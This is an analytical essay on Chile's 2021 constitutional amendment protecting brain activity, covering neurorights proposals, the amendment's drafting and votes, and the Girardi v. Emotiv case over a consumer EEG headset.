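# What Chile's neurorights amendment teaches about putting technology protections in constitutions

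## Neurorights and what it means to entrench them

Neurorights are proposed rights that would protect a person's brain and mind against misuse of neurotechnology, meaning devices and methods that record or change the activity of the nervous system. Scholars published the best-known proposals in 2017. In 2021 Chile became the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution, in a paragraph added to the provision on life and physical and psychological integrity (article 19, number 1). The Chilean Supreme Court first applied that paragraph in 2023, in a case against Emotiv, a company that sells headsets for recording brain signals. A country that wants to protect people against a new technology, including AI, can write the protection into its constitution or pass an ordinary law, and the choice affects what the protection does.

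### Headsets and neural data

The Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group that the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste helped to found, defines neurotechnology as any technology that records or interferes with brain activity. *Neuroderechos un intento de protección jurídica a las personas* (Silva and Aguilera, 2023) distinguishes invasive devices, which work through implants inside the skull, from non-invasive ones, which work from outside it. Surgeons use implants to treat Parkinson's disease, for example, by stimulating a region deep in the brain. The Emotiv headset is non-invasive and uses electroencephalography (EEG).

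EEG works because neurons signal to one another with small electrical currents. When many neurons near the surface of the brain are active together, their combined voltage reaches the scalp, weakened and blurred by the skull. A headset presses electrodes against the scalp, amplifies the tiny voltage differences between them and samples those differences many times a second, producing a wavy trace for each electrode. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, date the first human recording to 1924. The equipment has since become cheaper, and companies now sell wireless headsets for gaming, self-monitoring and controlling a phone.

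Researchers cannot read sentences from an EEG recording, and Ienca and Andorno concede that even brain scanners do not read thoughts. Researchers instead compare brain activity across tasks and draw inferences from the differences, which can still be revealing. In one experiment they describe, scientists determined with 70% accuracy whether a person was secretly planning to add or subtract two numbers, where guessing would give 50%. In another, researchers at Binghamton University recorded the brain signals of 45 volunteers reading 75 acronyms such as FBI and DVD, and a computer identified each volunteer with 94% accuracy. An EEG recording can therefore identify a person, somewhat as a fingerprint does, even when it reveals little about what they were thinking.

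Neural data are information recorded from the nervous system, such as the traces a headset picks up. Software often turns these traces into a score for attention or stress. Such scores and guesses are inferred mental data, which can also come from sources other than the brain. Yuste and Goering (2017), in *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, point to research in which typing patterns on personal devices could help doctors diagnose Parkinson's disease earlier. A law that protects only neural data would not cover typing patterns.

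Consumer headsets send their recordings to an app, and the company may keep them in the cloud. Ienca and Andorno note that someone can then get the data without being near the person who wore the headset.

### The two proposals of 2017

In *On Neurorights*, Ienca (2021) traces the idea to the early 2000s, when Glen Boire and Wrye Sententia, two writers on law and the mind, argued for "cognitive liberty", a fundamental right to control one's own consciousness.

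In a paper published in April 2017, Ienca and Andorno proposed four rights within international human rights law. Cognitive liberty, in the limited form they adopted, is the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. Mental privacy covers both the brain information a device records and the brain activity that produces it. Mental integrity is violated only when someone directly manipulates a person's neural signals, without consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. Psychological continuity protects a person's sense of being the same person over time, even when no harm results. Their example of a threat to it is advertising that uses stimuli too brief to notice.

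Ienca and Andorno accept that, in principle, data protection law could cover data decoded from a brain. They argue that existing privacy rights are still not enough, because privacy rules grew up around information people can choose to share or withhold. A person cannot filter brain signals in that way, and may not even know that a device is recording them. Ienca and Andorno also address the worry about "rights inflation", the tendency to call everything desirable a human right until the label means little. They respond by citing criteria from the international lawyer Philip Alston, one of which is that a new right be "sufficiently precise as to give rise to identifiable rights and obligations". They think their four rights pass. It looks doubtful that mental privacy is precise enough, though, because they leave open whether a court could order a brain scan of a suspect, which is one of the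 first things a judge would need to know.

In May 2017, a workshop at Columbia University brought together neuroscientists, clinicians, ethicists and AI engineers, including people from Google and the neurotechnology start-up Kernel. Yuste, Goering and their colleagues published the resulting article in *Nature* that November. The article was organised around four concerns: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation (the use of devices to raise mental or physical abilities), and bias. They wrote that these concerns "also apply to AI".

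They wanted companies to treat every user as having declined to share neural data until the user explicitly agrees, and governments to regulate the sale of such data strictly, perhaps on the model of laws against selling organs. To protect identity and agency, they proposed adding "neurorights" clauses to international treaties, and gave the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. They recognized that the Declaration does not bind states, so they also proposed a new international convention, with a United Nations working group to review whether states comply. At the national level they asked for public deliberation leading to laws and regulations, but they did not ask any country to amend its constitution.

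By March 2020 the four concerns had become five rights. SharpBrains' *Will these five NeuroRights help harness emerging neurotechnologies for the common good?* (2020) reproduced the list from the NeuroRights Initiative, Yuste's project at Columbia, about six months before Chilean senators filed the motion that became the amendment. In plain words, and with the Foundation's current wording alongside the older one, the five are:

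1. Mental privacy. People can keep data about their mental activity from disclosure. The 2020 version also called for strict regulation of the sale and use of neural data.
2. Personal identity. Technology must not disrupt a person's sense of self, or blur the line between the person's own thinking and what a machine feeds in.
3. Free will, which the Foundation now calls agency. People make their own decisions, without manipulation through neurotechnology.
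4. Fair access to mental augmentation. If devices can improve memory or concentration, rules should spread the benefit fairly.
5. Protection from algorithmic bias. People have protection against prejudice that a technology introduces or makes worse.

The fifth right reaches furthest beyond the brain. The *Nature* article illustrates it with a study of Google's advertising system, which showed women postings for worse-paid jobs than it showed men. That kind of bias can harm people who never use a neural device. The fourth is an odd right because the Foundation phrases it as a call for guidelines, and it is hard to see whom an individual would sue over a missing guideline.

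Supporters of neurorights disagree about how new these rights are. Ienca and Andorno argued for new rights, or at least for reworking old ones. The Foundation now writes that neurorights "are not new human rights" and that they rest on existing treaties or on further interpretation of them. If that is correct, a country's courts could provide much of the same protection without changes to any legal text.

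### Entrenchment

Entrenching a rule means placing it where changing it takes more than an ordinary legislative majority. A legislature can pass a statute by an ordinary majority, and a later legislature can repeal it in the same way. Most countries require a larger majority to change the constitution, and some add a referendum or a second vote after an election. A constitution also ranks above statutes, so a court with the power to review legislation can set aside a statute that conflicts with it.

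People want to entrench a rule when they do not trust later majorities with it. Suppose a parliament requires companies to get a user's consent before selling neural data. Companies that dislike the requirement need only persuade the next governing majority if it is in a statute, but they also need some of the opposition if it is in the constitution. This also makes a badly drafted rule harder to correct.

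How much a country entrenches also depends on whether its constitution contains a full rule or only an instruction that lawmakers make one. Such an instruction is hard to remove, but the rules made under it are as easy to change as any other statute.

### Rights and mandates

A right here means a protection that a person can ask a court to enforce. Chile's constitution guarantees the right to life, for instance, so a patient whom a hospital refuses to treat can ask a judge to step in. A mandate to the legislature is a constitutional sentence that directs lawmakers to regulate a subject but leaves the content to a later law. Part of Chile's 2021 clause does this by leaving the conditions for using technology on people to statute.

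In *Deciding not to decide*, Ginsburg and Dixon (2011) call mandates like this "by law" clauses and treat them as a way for drafters to postpone a decision. They distinguish them from vague wording, which also postpones a decision but doesn't name who will make it. In practice, vague wording tends to leave the decision to judges, while a "by law" clause gives it to legislators. Such a clause makes a subject constitutional but leaves almost all the substance to later decision-makers, according to the article's summary on the United Nations mediation site UN Peacemaker. If they never act, a person with a complaint may have little to rely on.

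The line between a clause that protects people directly and one that instructs lawmakers to do so is less firm in court than on paper. La Ley al Día (2023), a Chilean legal news service, quotes the Supreme Court describing the 2021 clause as "a direct mandate of protection", although much of its text is addressed to lawmakers.

### Chile's protection action

A Chilean's ability to enforce a constitutional right quickly depends largely on the protection action (*recurso de protección*), a procedure that dates from 1976. Navarro Beltrán (2012), in *35 años del recurso de protección*, quotes the reasoning in the constitutional act that created it, that even a perfect declaration of rights is illusory without remedies to back it. The action is now in article 20 of the constitution.

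Academia Judicial de Chile's *El rol judicial en los procedimientos ante las Cortes de Apelaciones* (2024), a training text for judges, explains how the action works. The affected person can file it, or anyone else can file it in that person's name, even without a power of attorney. Either can file on a plain sheet of paper or by electronic message. Companies and groups can use the action too, but Navarro Beltrán stresses that a specific person must have a direct interest at stake, so a campaigner cannot bring a case on behalf of the public. The defendant may be the state or a private party, which is essential for neurotechnology because the likely defendant is a company.

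A person must file the petition with a Court of Appeals within 30 calendar days of the act, or of learning about it. If a device keeps collecting or storing data, it is unclear when the 30 days start. According to the Academia Judicial, some lawyers count from the first act, while others allow a filing for as long as the effects last. Chile's Supreme Court restated in November 2024 that the Court of Appeals first checks whether the person filed in time and whether the petition mentions facts that could breach one of the rights listed in article 20 (Corte Suprema, 2024). The Court of Appeals then asks the defendant for a report, usually within about eight days, and can order that the situation stay unchanged in the meantime.

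After the hearing, the court has five working days to rule, or two for a few rights, including those in article 19, number 1. The 2021 clause is in that number, so a claim based on it gets the shorter deadline. The actual wait is longer because the deadline starts to run only when the case is ready for judgment. After the ruling, either side has five working days to appeal to the Supreme Court.

Article 20 covers only the rights it lists, including life and physical and psychological integrity, equality before the law, privacy, freedom of expression, assembly and property. It leaves out most social rights, such as the right to education. To win, a claimant must indisputably hold a listed right and show that an arbitrary or illegal act or omission takes away, disturbs or threatens its exercise. The court can then order whatever it thinks will restore the rule of law, including measures nobody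 requested. It does not award damages, and the losing side can still dispute the underlying right in an ordinary lawsuit.

Chileans use the action often. Navarro Beltrán counts 32,045 filings in the Courts of Appeals in 2011, and 3,805 of the successful cases before the Supreme Court that year concerned health contracts, more than any other subject.

The recurso de protección, Chile's constitutional protection action, has limits that matter in technology cases. It has no evidence stage, so although the parties attach documents and the court may order further inquiries, nobody has to bring experts to testify about what a device records or what an algorithm can infer from it. Courts sometimes turn away disputes that they think need a full trial. The penalties for ignoring a ruling are also light: a private warning, a written censure, a fine of one to five monthly tax units (a few hundred US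 dollars at most), or, for officials, suspension for up to four months. A fine that small would do little to deter a foreign manufacturer.

### Four tests

Four tests help decide whether a protection against a technology belongs in a constitution or in an ordinary law. The first is vagueness, or whether a company, a citizen and a judge could at least roughly agree on what the wording forbids. The second is enforceability, or whether a person harmed by the technology can get a court or regulator to order a change, and whether the defendant will then have to comply. The third is durability, or how likely the protection is to survive a change of government, in practice as well as on paper. The fourth is whether the drafters relied on early technical assumptions that may turn out to be wrong while the text is still hard to change. One such assumption is that a machine must record the brain to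 learn about the mind.

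## How Chile's 2021 amendment was written and what it says

The 2021 clause is two sentences long. The first requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect life and physical and psychological integrity. The second leaves the rules for using that development on people to a statute, which must give special protection to brain activity and the information it produces. Neither sentence mentions neurorights, the mind or consent. The senators who started the process had proposed a rather different text, centered on a ban on using technology to interfere with people without their consent.

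### Girardi, Yuste and the Congreso del Futuro

Guido Girardi chaired the Senate committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation. He was also a leading figure in the Congreso del Futuro, a free yearly event at which the Senate hosts about a hundred scientists and philosophers. In the *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383*, the congressional library's compilation of the Senate papers, Girardi recalls that Yuste came to the Congreso three times and on the second visit told the senators that neuroscientists were worried about where their field was heading. Girardi compared this to Einstein's warnings about nuclear energy. Another senator, Kenneth Pugh, remembered the discussion starting at a session in San Pedro de Atacama, in the northern desert.

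Yuste spoke for the Morningside Group, the scientists and ethicists behind the 2017 *Nature* article. He also met the deans of the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, whose rector took a personal interest. Girardi and Yuste gave slightly different accounts of who wrote the text. Girardi credited almost all of it to some 25 neuroscientists working with the Catholic University. Yuste gave more of the credit to the university's team and said his own part was helping to channel the work.

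Senators Girardi, Carolina Goic, Francisco Chahuán, Juan Antonio Coloma and Alfonso De Urresti signed the motion of 7 October 2020. Chahuán and Coloma were from parties that supported the president, Sebastián Piñera, and the other three belonged to the opposition. The five senators also introduced a companion neurorights bill, and the committee studied the two together. Piñera backed the project and offered to promote it to other South American governments.

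Girardi's main argument for hurrying was that parliaments regulate technology too late. He told the Senate that Chile's digital television law was obsolete by the time Congress finished it, and that the social media platforms had grown too powerful to control. He wanted rules on neurotechnology before companies began selling it widely.

Some of what he told his colleagues about the technology went well beyond the evidence they had. He said that devices could already read thoughts and even the unconscious, and that Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, had a system for passing thoughts from one brain to another. The motion described a much more modest Neuralink demonstration, which recorded a pig's neural activity as it ran around its pen. Yuste told the committee that no company was yet selling a neurotechnology product he would call worrying. Facebook's project for typing by thought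 had got as far as moving a cursor, and its next goal was a vocabulary of a hundred words. The senators were legislating on the basis of a forecast, which is reasonable but makes the choice of technical terms riskier.

### From a ban to an instruction

The motion's clause stated that physical and psychological integrity allows people to fully enjoy their individual identity and freedom. It barred any "authority or individual" from using any technological mechanism to increase, diminish or disturb that integrity "without due consent". Only a statute could limit the right or set the requirements for valid consent.

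A judge could have applied this rule immediately, at least crudely. The claimant would have had to show that someone used technology to disturb their integrity without their consent. The rule was also technology-neutral, meaning that it named the interest at stake and not a device or a signal, and it did not contain the word "brain".

The proposed clause did not name the five neurorights either. The signatories listed them in the reasons for the motion and used "mental indemnity" (*indemnidad mental*, roughly the mind's freedom from harm) in its title. Yuste told the committee that "psychological integrity" was meant to sum up privacy, freedom, consent, dignity and identity, which a statute would then develop. So no one removed the named neurorights from the clause during drafting. The signatories had always intended to leave them to statute, and described the new right as open-textured,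 with lawmakers and judges to work out its content.

María Teresa Muñoz, vice-rector for research at the Universidad Católica del Maule, criticized the consent rule early on because it seemed to let anyone disturb a person's integrity as long as the person agreed. She also asked what would happen to people with intellectual disabilities who could not give valid consent. The companion bill used the same wording, and in a comment on it she noted that "authority or individual" might leave out entities and groups. This was a serious gap because it might have let companies escape the ban.

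After the Senate approved the motion in principle, President Piñera and two senators proposed amendments in January 2021. Piñera wanted to replace the whole text with one sentence, nearly identical to the one that now opens the clause. His sentence did not mention the brain, consent or a future statute.

Girardi instead proposed adding "brain inviolability" to the rights to life and integrity, and allowing access to neural activity only if a statute provided for it and the person consented. He also wanted to add mental privacy and neural data to article 19, number 4, which protects private life and personal data. Taken literally, his wording would have stopped a hospital from recording a willing patient's EEG until a statute provided for it.

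Coloma proposed protecting identity and freedom against changes caused by "any type of medical intervention". That wording would have covered implants, but probably not a headset bought for gaming.

The science minister, Andrés Couve, a neuroscientist, argued in committee for including only the essential rules, to keep the structure of article 19 and avoid disturbing other rights. At the next sitting he presented a compromise that his ministry had worked out with the senators' advisers. His chief of staff, Diego Izquierdo, explained that the opening sentence closely followed the president's amendment and that the mention of brain activity kept part of Girardi's proposal. The instruction to lawmakers copied the approach of the privacy guarantee, which also leaves the details to statute, and Izquierdo added that the statute could pass matters on to lower-ranking regulations. The compromise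 dropped the consent rule and the references to identity and freedom.

Two lawyers then disagreed about the word "mental". Paulina Ramos, of the Catholic University's bioethics centre, had earlier suggested replacing physical and psychological integrity with "mental indemnity". She now asked the committee to consider adding "mental" alongside "physical" and "psychological". Lorena Donoso, who teaches law and technology at the Universidad de Chile, thought this would lead interpreters to read the clause as being only about neurorights, when it ought to cover every way science and technology might affect people. The committee left the word out. In the recorded discussion, nobody raised the equally good objection that "mental" is hard to define.

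Donoso's concern also applies to the compromise, since it singles out brain activity. *Ley N° 21.383* (2021), a note by the law firm Carey, described the reform as protecting neurorights at the constitutional level, although the clause does not contain the word "neurorights".

The committee adopted the compromise by three votes to none. Yuste supported it and said the changes made the text more precise. The clause did become more precise about what it protects, since it now mentions brain activity, but it became much less precise about what it prohibits. A few days later Girardi told the full Senate that the Morningside Group had written the entire amendment. That was hardly accurate by then, because the senators were voting on the compromise.

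The wording changed again after it left the Senate:

| | Motion, October 2020 | Senate text, April 2021 | Law in force, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statement | Integrity lets people enjoy identity and freedom | Science and technology serve people and respect life and integrity | Same as the Senate text |
| Direct ban | No technological interference with integrity without consent | None | None |
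| Role of statute | Only a statute may limit the right or define consent | Statute sets requirements and conditions for use on people | Statute sets requirements, conditions and restrictions |
| Brain activity | Not mentioned | Statute must "tend towards" safeguarding it | Statute must safeguard it |

The last change replaced the verb *propender* (to tend towards) with *resguardar* (to safeguard). A legislature can claim to have tended towards a goal without reaching it, whereas a court can measure a statute against a duty to safeguard. The library's record ends with the Senate's letter to the Chamber of Deputies, so it does not show who asked for the firmer verb or for the word "restrictions".

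### The votes

Changing the chapter on constitutional rights required the votes of two thirds of the sitting members of each house, which meant 29 of the 43 senators. The Senate approved the motion in principle on 16 December 2020 by 37 votes to none, and the compromise text on 21 April 2021 by 39 to none. The Chamber of Deputies reportedly passed the amendment by 143 votes to none, with one abstention. It became law on 25 October 2021 as *Ley Núm. 21.383* (Diario Oficial, 2021), and its title no longer mentioned mental indemnity or neurotechnology.

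Senators were less certain than the vote tallies suggest. In December, José Miguel Insulza abstained, then changed his vote after Francisco Huenchumilla, who was voting in favour, asked the committee to hear from specialists in constitutional law. Huenchumilla had noticed that the lawyer invited to testify, Ciro Colombara, was a litigator. Eduardo Aldunate, a professor of constitutional law, attended the committee's later sittings, but the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile record contains no remarks from him. In April, Insulza still wondered whether Chile had the knowledge to turn the amendment into a sensible statute, but said he was setting his doubts aside.

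The senators also knew that the constitution they were amending might not last, because Chile was about to elect a convention to write a new one. Insulza expected the old text to be gone within two years and hoped the convention would keep the clause. Ricardo Lagos Weber thought the amendment would at least contribute to the convention's debate. For some of them, the vote was partly a way to influence the next constitution, which may help explain why an amendment with so few definitions met so little resistance.

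### What each phrase binds

The amendment says that "scientific and technological development shall be at the service of people" but does not assign this duty to anyone in particular. Companies cannot claim to be exempt, because article 6 makes the constitution binding on every person, institution and group as well as on the state. It is unclear, however, what would count as a breach. A headset that scores stress might serve the worker who wears it, the employer who paid for it or the manufacturer that keeps the recordings, and "people" could include all of them. Coloma called the phrase a principle of application. It could influence how a judge interprets another rule, but a claimant seems unlikely to win on it alone.

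"It shall be carried out with respect for life and physical and psychological integrity" is the part of the clause closest to an ordinary right. It binds anyone who develops or uses a technology, and a person can enforce it through the protection action. The signatories of the motion gave this means of enforcement as a reason for putting the text in number 1, which already guaranteed life and integrity in its opening words. The words "carried out" may add something new, since they suggest that researchers and companies must respect integrity while they are building a technology and not only when they sell it. Even so, a challenge to a laboratory project would usually fail, because the project would not threaten a specific person's right.

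*The law shall regulate the requirements, conditions and restrictions for its use on people.* This clause requires Congress to legislate, but it sets no deadline, no penalty for inaction and no default rule for the meantime. "Its" refers to scientific and technological development in general, so the mandate covers gene editing and facial recognition as much as headsets, and Congress could never regulate all of it in one statute. The words "requirements" and "conditions" imply that using technology on people is normally lawful, while "restrictions" shows that Congress may limit some uses. The motion had said that "only" a statute could set limits. Without that word, and given Izquierdo's remark about regulations, the government has more room to fill in details by decree.

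*It must especially protect brain activity, as well as the information that comes from it.* "It" still refers to the law, so the words that made the clause famous are grammatically addressed to lawmakers, and a company does not break them by recording brain signals. They affect the content of a future statute. If Congress passed a law on neurotechnology that left recordings unprotected, a litigant could argue before the Constitutional Court that it had ignored an explicit instruction. "Especially" gives brain activity priority without indicating how much. "Information that comes from it" covers neural data, and plausibly the scores that software makes from them.

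The term "brain activity" is broader than neural activity, the term in Girardi's amendment. Pedro Maldonado, a neuroscientist at the Universidad de Chile, had warned the committee about a similar definition in the companion bill, because some devices measure blood flow in the brain and not the firing of neurons. A company could have used such a device to stay outside the law. "Brain activity" covers both kinds of device.

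On this reading, which is stricter than the Supreme Court's, a person can enforce only the phrase about respecting integrity until a statute implements the protection of the brain.

### Was it redundant?

Some senators themselves raised the possibility that the amendment was redundant. Rabindranath Quinteros told the Senate about a Universidad de Valparaíso document, according to which the reform would guard old human rights against new threats. Huenchumilla said that the constitution already protected psychological integrity, and that courts in the United States and Colombia adapt existing provisions to new circumstances. Chilean academics including Alejandra Zúñiga Fajuri, Danielle Zaror, Pablo López and Raúl Madrid, some with co-authors, have argued more fully that article 19, numbers 1 and 4, and existing statutes already covered what the amendment was supposed to protect.

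One way to test whether the amendment added protection is to look for a misuse that the older provisions would miss. Stimulating a person's brain without consent and altering their mood violates the psychological integrity that number 1 already guaranteed. A company that sells a customer's brain recordings intrudes on private life and mishandles personal data, which number 4 has protected expressly since 2018. A person can use the protection action under either number. It is difficult to think of an abuse of a brain device that neither would cover.

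Yuste answered that the existing protection was weak in practice. He told the committee that if a company sold a brain-computer device, only consumer law would apply to the sale, and its safeguards were minimal. He wanted to require the much stricter consent that doctors must obtain for an organ transplant. This is a good argument for a new statute, but Congress did not obviously need to amend the constitution to pass one, since it had already regulated medical treatment and personal data by statute. Coloma told the committee that the amendment technically had to come first, but the record contains no legal reason for this.

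Ramos asked why the text belonged in number 1 and not with privacy in number 4, and Colombara replied with a different defence of the amendment. He said that someone who reads a person's thoughts invades their privacy, but someone who makes them think or want something goes further by taking away their capacity to decide, which number 4 alone would not cover. He admitted that the placement was open to debate, and Girardi said he leaned towards putting it with privacy. Colombara's distinction is useful, but it answers only a critic who relies on number 4 alone, because number 1 mentioned psychological integrity long before 2021.

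Colombara also reported early results from a study of 14 countries by a group of lawyers. None of the countries regulated neurorights or neural data, but most had data protection laws with a category of "sensitive data", and most considered neural data to belong there. He took the absence of specific rules as a reason for Chile to go first. The findings also suggest that adding a category to a data statute would provide much of the needed protection, at least for stored recordings.

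Yuste, Girardi and the legal scholars María Isabel Cornejo-Plaza and Carlos Amunátegui argue that naming an interest gives it its own status. The signatories made a version of this argument when they wrote that neural data are more than ordinary personal data and need special protection. They pointed to the modern right to privacy, which they traced to an 1890 article by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. The comparison supports them up to a point, because courts found it easier to protect privacy once it had a name. But Warren and Brandeis argued that judges could already protect privacy under the common law, without a constitutional amendment, which is closer to the critics' view of neurorights.

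Naming brain activity has two practical effects. First, claimants no longer have to persuade a judge that the constitution protects an EEG recording. This is probably a modest benefit, since number 4 already covers personal data and a recording linked to a customer's account is personal data. The clause therefore looks largely redundant as a right, and the 2023 ruling against Emotiv cannot settle whether it is, because the Supreme Court relied on number 4 as well as number 1. Second, the clause gives Congress a duty concerning the brain, which the older text did not.

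The instruction has little effect if lawmakers ignore it, and senators had reason to worry that they would. Goic reminded her colleagues twice that Congress had been unable to finish a simpler task, reforming the personal data law. Quinteros mentioned people who found it contradictory to protect the brain in the constitution when the state could not defend the rights already there. He voted in favour anyway because he thought the country needed at least a starting point.

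### Protecting the brain or the person

Some critics also object that a constitution should protect people rather than brains. They argue that the whole person, not the brain alone, thinks, decides and has secrets, so a rule that treats brain activity as the thing to protect confuses a part with the whole.

The Senate's discussion offers support for this objection. Ennio Vivaldi, then rector of the Universidad de Chile, told the committee that when a mother touches her child's head, the child's nervous system releases substances much like tranquillisers. Goic used a similar example on the floor. Every conversation changes brain activity, so the change can't be what makes an intervention wrong. Goic said the difference was that another party acts on us for its own purpose, outside our freedom. A description of the brain would not reveal this, because it concerns how one person treats another.

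The defenders' best reply is that the clause gives rights to people, not brains. Article 19 guarantees its rights to "all persons" and protects brain activity for their sake. It also protects homes and private correspondence, and no one concludes from this that houses have rights. The signatories also wrote that they understood "the brain" to include its mental dimension as well as the physical organ. This seems to me a sufficient answer to the charge of confusion against the text in force.

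The objection is stronger against the earlier drafts. Girardi's "brain inviolability" would have been listed beside life and integrity, as if the brain were protected in its own right. The companion bill had a similar problem because it gave neural data the status of an organ. Quinteros criticised that analogy in the first debate, arguing that a person who lets someone else control their mind gives up functions, possibly remotely, while the organ stays in place.

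The practical side of the objection still applies after the change of wording. Girardi's own examples of manipulation included Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used people's data to influence votes, and the dating app Tinder, neither of which recorded anyone's brain. A person loses as much when a company infers their moods from phone use as when it reads them from a headset, but the clause requires special protection only in the second case. The October 2020 motion made no such distinction, because it banned interference through "any technological mechanism".

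## Girardi v. Emotiv: the first ruling and what followed it

Less than six months after the 2021 clause took effect, Guido Girardi, one of its authors, relied on it to sue Emotiv. He lost in the Santiago Court of Appeals in May 2023 but won in the Supreme Court that August, in what commentators soon called the world's first judgment on neurorights. His victory was limited because the Court of Appeals had already ordered Emotiv to delete his recordings, and the health authority that the Supreme Court asked to review the headset concluded that it had no power to regulate the device.

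### The headset and the lawsuit

The Emotiv Insight is a wireless headband that records EEG through five electrodes. *En defensa de los neuroderechos* (Sánchez, Colombara and Monti, 2024) collects comments on the case from some forty specialists. The dates below come from the chapter by Monti, legal director of the Kamanau Foundation, which backed the lawsuit. Girardi ordered the headset from Emotiv's website on 28 February 2022. On 7 April he opened an account in the company's cloud and accepted its terms. He accepted them again when he linked the headset to Emotiv's program on his computer.

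Girardi was using the free licence. Emotiv told him that he needed the paid "PRO" licence to export or import recordings, and that it would hold his data in the cloud until he bought one. He decided not to pay and made a recording anyway. In court he said he learned only afterwards that Emotiv had stored it, which seems hard to reconcile with Monti's account of the warning.

On 16 April 2022, Girardi filed a protection action in the Santiago Court of Appeals. He claimed that Emotiv did not adequately protect its users' brain information and had violated five guarantees: the 2021 clause, the older right to physical and psychological integrity, private life, freedom of conscience, and property. He said someone could hack a recording on a company's server, trace it back to him, sell it, or use it for purposes he had not agreed to.

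Girardi also relied on Law 19.628, Chile's 1999 data protection law. Article 11 requires anyone who keeps personal data to look after it with due care, and article 13 lets people have their data deleted or blocked. He objected that Emotiv kept brain information for scientific and historical research even after a user had closed the account.

Girardi asked the court to make Emotiv change its privacy policy for users in Chile, stop selling the Insight there until it did, and delete his recordings immediately. Emotiv is based in San Francisco, so his lawyers also had to argue that a Chilean court could hear the case. They pointed to earlier protection actions in which Courts of Appeals had contacted foreign companies by email. The court did the same, and Emotiv answered in November 2022.

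### Emotiv's defence

Emotiv accused Girardi of misusing the protection action and denied doing anything illegal or arbitrary (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023). It argued that it sold the Insight for self-monitoring and field research, not as a medical device. It said its documents explained the terms in detail and asked for express consent to the processing of personal and brain data, which Girardi had given. According to Emotiv, he could have withdrawn his consent at any time, but he never asked the company to delete anything and did not reply to its emails on the subject. It also argued that the dangers he listed were hypothetical and that any service that handles personal data exposes its users to them.

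Emotiv kept data for research but argued that they were fully anonymised, encrypted and separate from users' personal data. Under Law 19.628, information that nobody can link to an identifiable person counts as "statistical data", and the rest of the statute does not apply to it.

But Emotiv also described its practice as pseudonymisation, which means replacing a person's name with a code and storing the key separately. Anyone with the key can link the data back to the person, whereas anonymous data have no such key.

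Juan Córdoba-Marentes, a legal scholar at the Universidad de La Sabana in Colombia, compared Emotiv's privacy policies for the volume that Sánchez and colleagues edited. The August 2020 policy, which was in force when Girardi bought the headset, treated EEG data as personal information. By accepting it, a user allowed Emotiv to share individual recordings for research and to sell or transfer personal data to others. In June 2022, two months after the lawsuit began, Emotiv changed the policy to state that EEG data were not personal information because they could not identify the user, although the policy's description of the data stayed the same.

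Under the new policy, each account still had an "anonymous" identification number connecting it to the recordings, so Córdoba-Marentes concludes that Emotiv was only pseudonymising them. That looks right, at least for the recordings in user accounts, because Emotiv said it was willing to delete Girardi's data, which it could do only if it could find them. He also notes that the privacy policy let users withdraw their consent, while the terms of use gave Emotiv a perpetual and irrevocable licence over their brain data.

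### The Court of Appeals

Before deciding, the Court of Appeals asked the authorities whether the Insight needed a permit. Bravo (2024), a Chilean administrative lawyer writing in the *Revista de Derecho Administrativo*, quotes their replies of April and May 2023. The ISP, the public health authority, answered that the headset could be sold without authorisation because it was not subject to compulsory assessment or registration, but that importing it required a customs destination certificate. The health ministry agreed about sales. The customs service found no certificate in the import file.

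The court ruled on 24 May 2023 (docket number, or Rol, 49852-2022), after thirteen months in a procedure meant to be fast. Pino Pino (2025) sets out the court's reasoning in detail in *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre "neuroderechos"*, a commentary in the law review of the Universidad Católica de la Santísima Concepción.

The judges saw the dispute mainly as a matter of contract and personal data. Girardi had bought a product and agreed to its terms at each step, and Law 19.628 allows a company to process personal data when the person expressly consents. The judges found no evidence that Emotiv had been careless or had refused to delete anything. They also held that a threat to a constitutional right must be present, concrete and serious, and that Girardi had described things that might happen to any user of any platform.

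The court therefore rejected the action, but it ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data within 15 days, since the company had said it was willing to. Many later descriptions of the case leave out that Girardi obtained the deletion despite losing, and that the order did not depend on the 2021 clause.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

Girardi appealed, and on 9 August 2023 the Third Chamber of the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in his favour (Rol 105.065-2023). Ángela Vivanco wrote the judgment. The chamber deleted most of the lower court's reasoning and replaced it with ten short paragraphs.

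The court began by quoting the 2021 clause and some of the reasons that Girardi and the other senators gave for their motion. Those reasons accompanied the October 2020 text, which the Senate later replaced, so they are an uncertain guide to the clause that Congress passed. The court then called the clause a direct mandate of protection and cited it alongside international texts on science and human rights, including two UNESCO declarations and a treaty article on the right to benefit from scientific progress.

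The court next considered Law 20.120, a 2006 statute on scientific research in human beings. Article 11 requires prior, express, free and informed consent. The participant must know the aims, benefits and risks of the research and sign a record of consent, which the head of the research and the director of the institution also sign. If the terms change significantly, the researchers must ask for consent again.

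The court used this article to answer Emotiv's argument about anonymised data. Emotiv had not first addressed whether the user had agreed to research at all. The court held that a customer who buys a device and accepts its terms has not agreed to take part in a study, which requires specific consent that identifies the purpose of the research. This is the most persuasive part of the judgment, and it does not depend on anything special about the brain. Emotiv held the recordings in identifiable form before it anonymised them, so it was fair to ask what the user had permitted at that point. However, the court did not find that Emotiv had used Girardi's recording in any study.

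After consent, the judges considered the device itself. They reasoned that doctors used to measure the brain's electrical activity only in medical settings, and that consumer devices raise problems the health authority had not studied. They concluded that it was "absolutely" necessary for the relevant authority to examine such technology before allowing its sale and use in Chile.

In the ninth paragraph of its ruling, the court held that Emotiv had violated article 19, numbers 1 and 4, of the constitution by selling the Insight without all the relevant authorisations and without an evaluation by the health authority. This basis is surprising because Girardi had mainly complained about how Emotiv handled his data. It is also hard to reconcile with the report the court had summarised a few paragraphs earlier, in which the ISP said that sellers needed no authorisation. The judges did not explain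 why they thought the ISP was mistaken.

### The two orders

The court ordered the ISP and the customs service to evaluate the headset "in use of their powers" and decide whatever the law required, so that its sale, use and data handling would comply with the rules. It also ordered Emotiv to delete, without further formalities, everything the company had stored in its cloud or portals in connection with Girardi's use of the device.

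| Girardi's request | Court of Appeals, May 2023 | Supreme Court, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| New privacy policy for users in Chile | Refused | Not ordered |
| No sales until the policy changes | Refused | Not ordered, but the ISP and customs must review the device |
| Deletion of his recordings | Ordered within 15 days | Ordered without further formalities |
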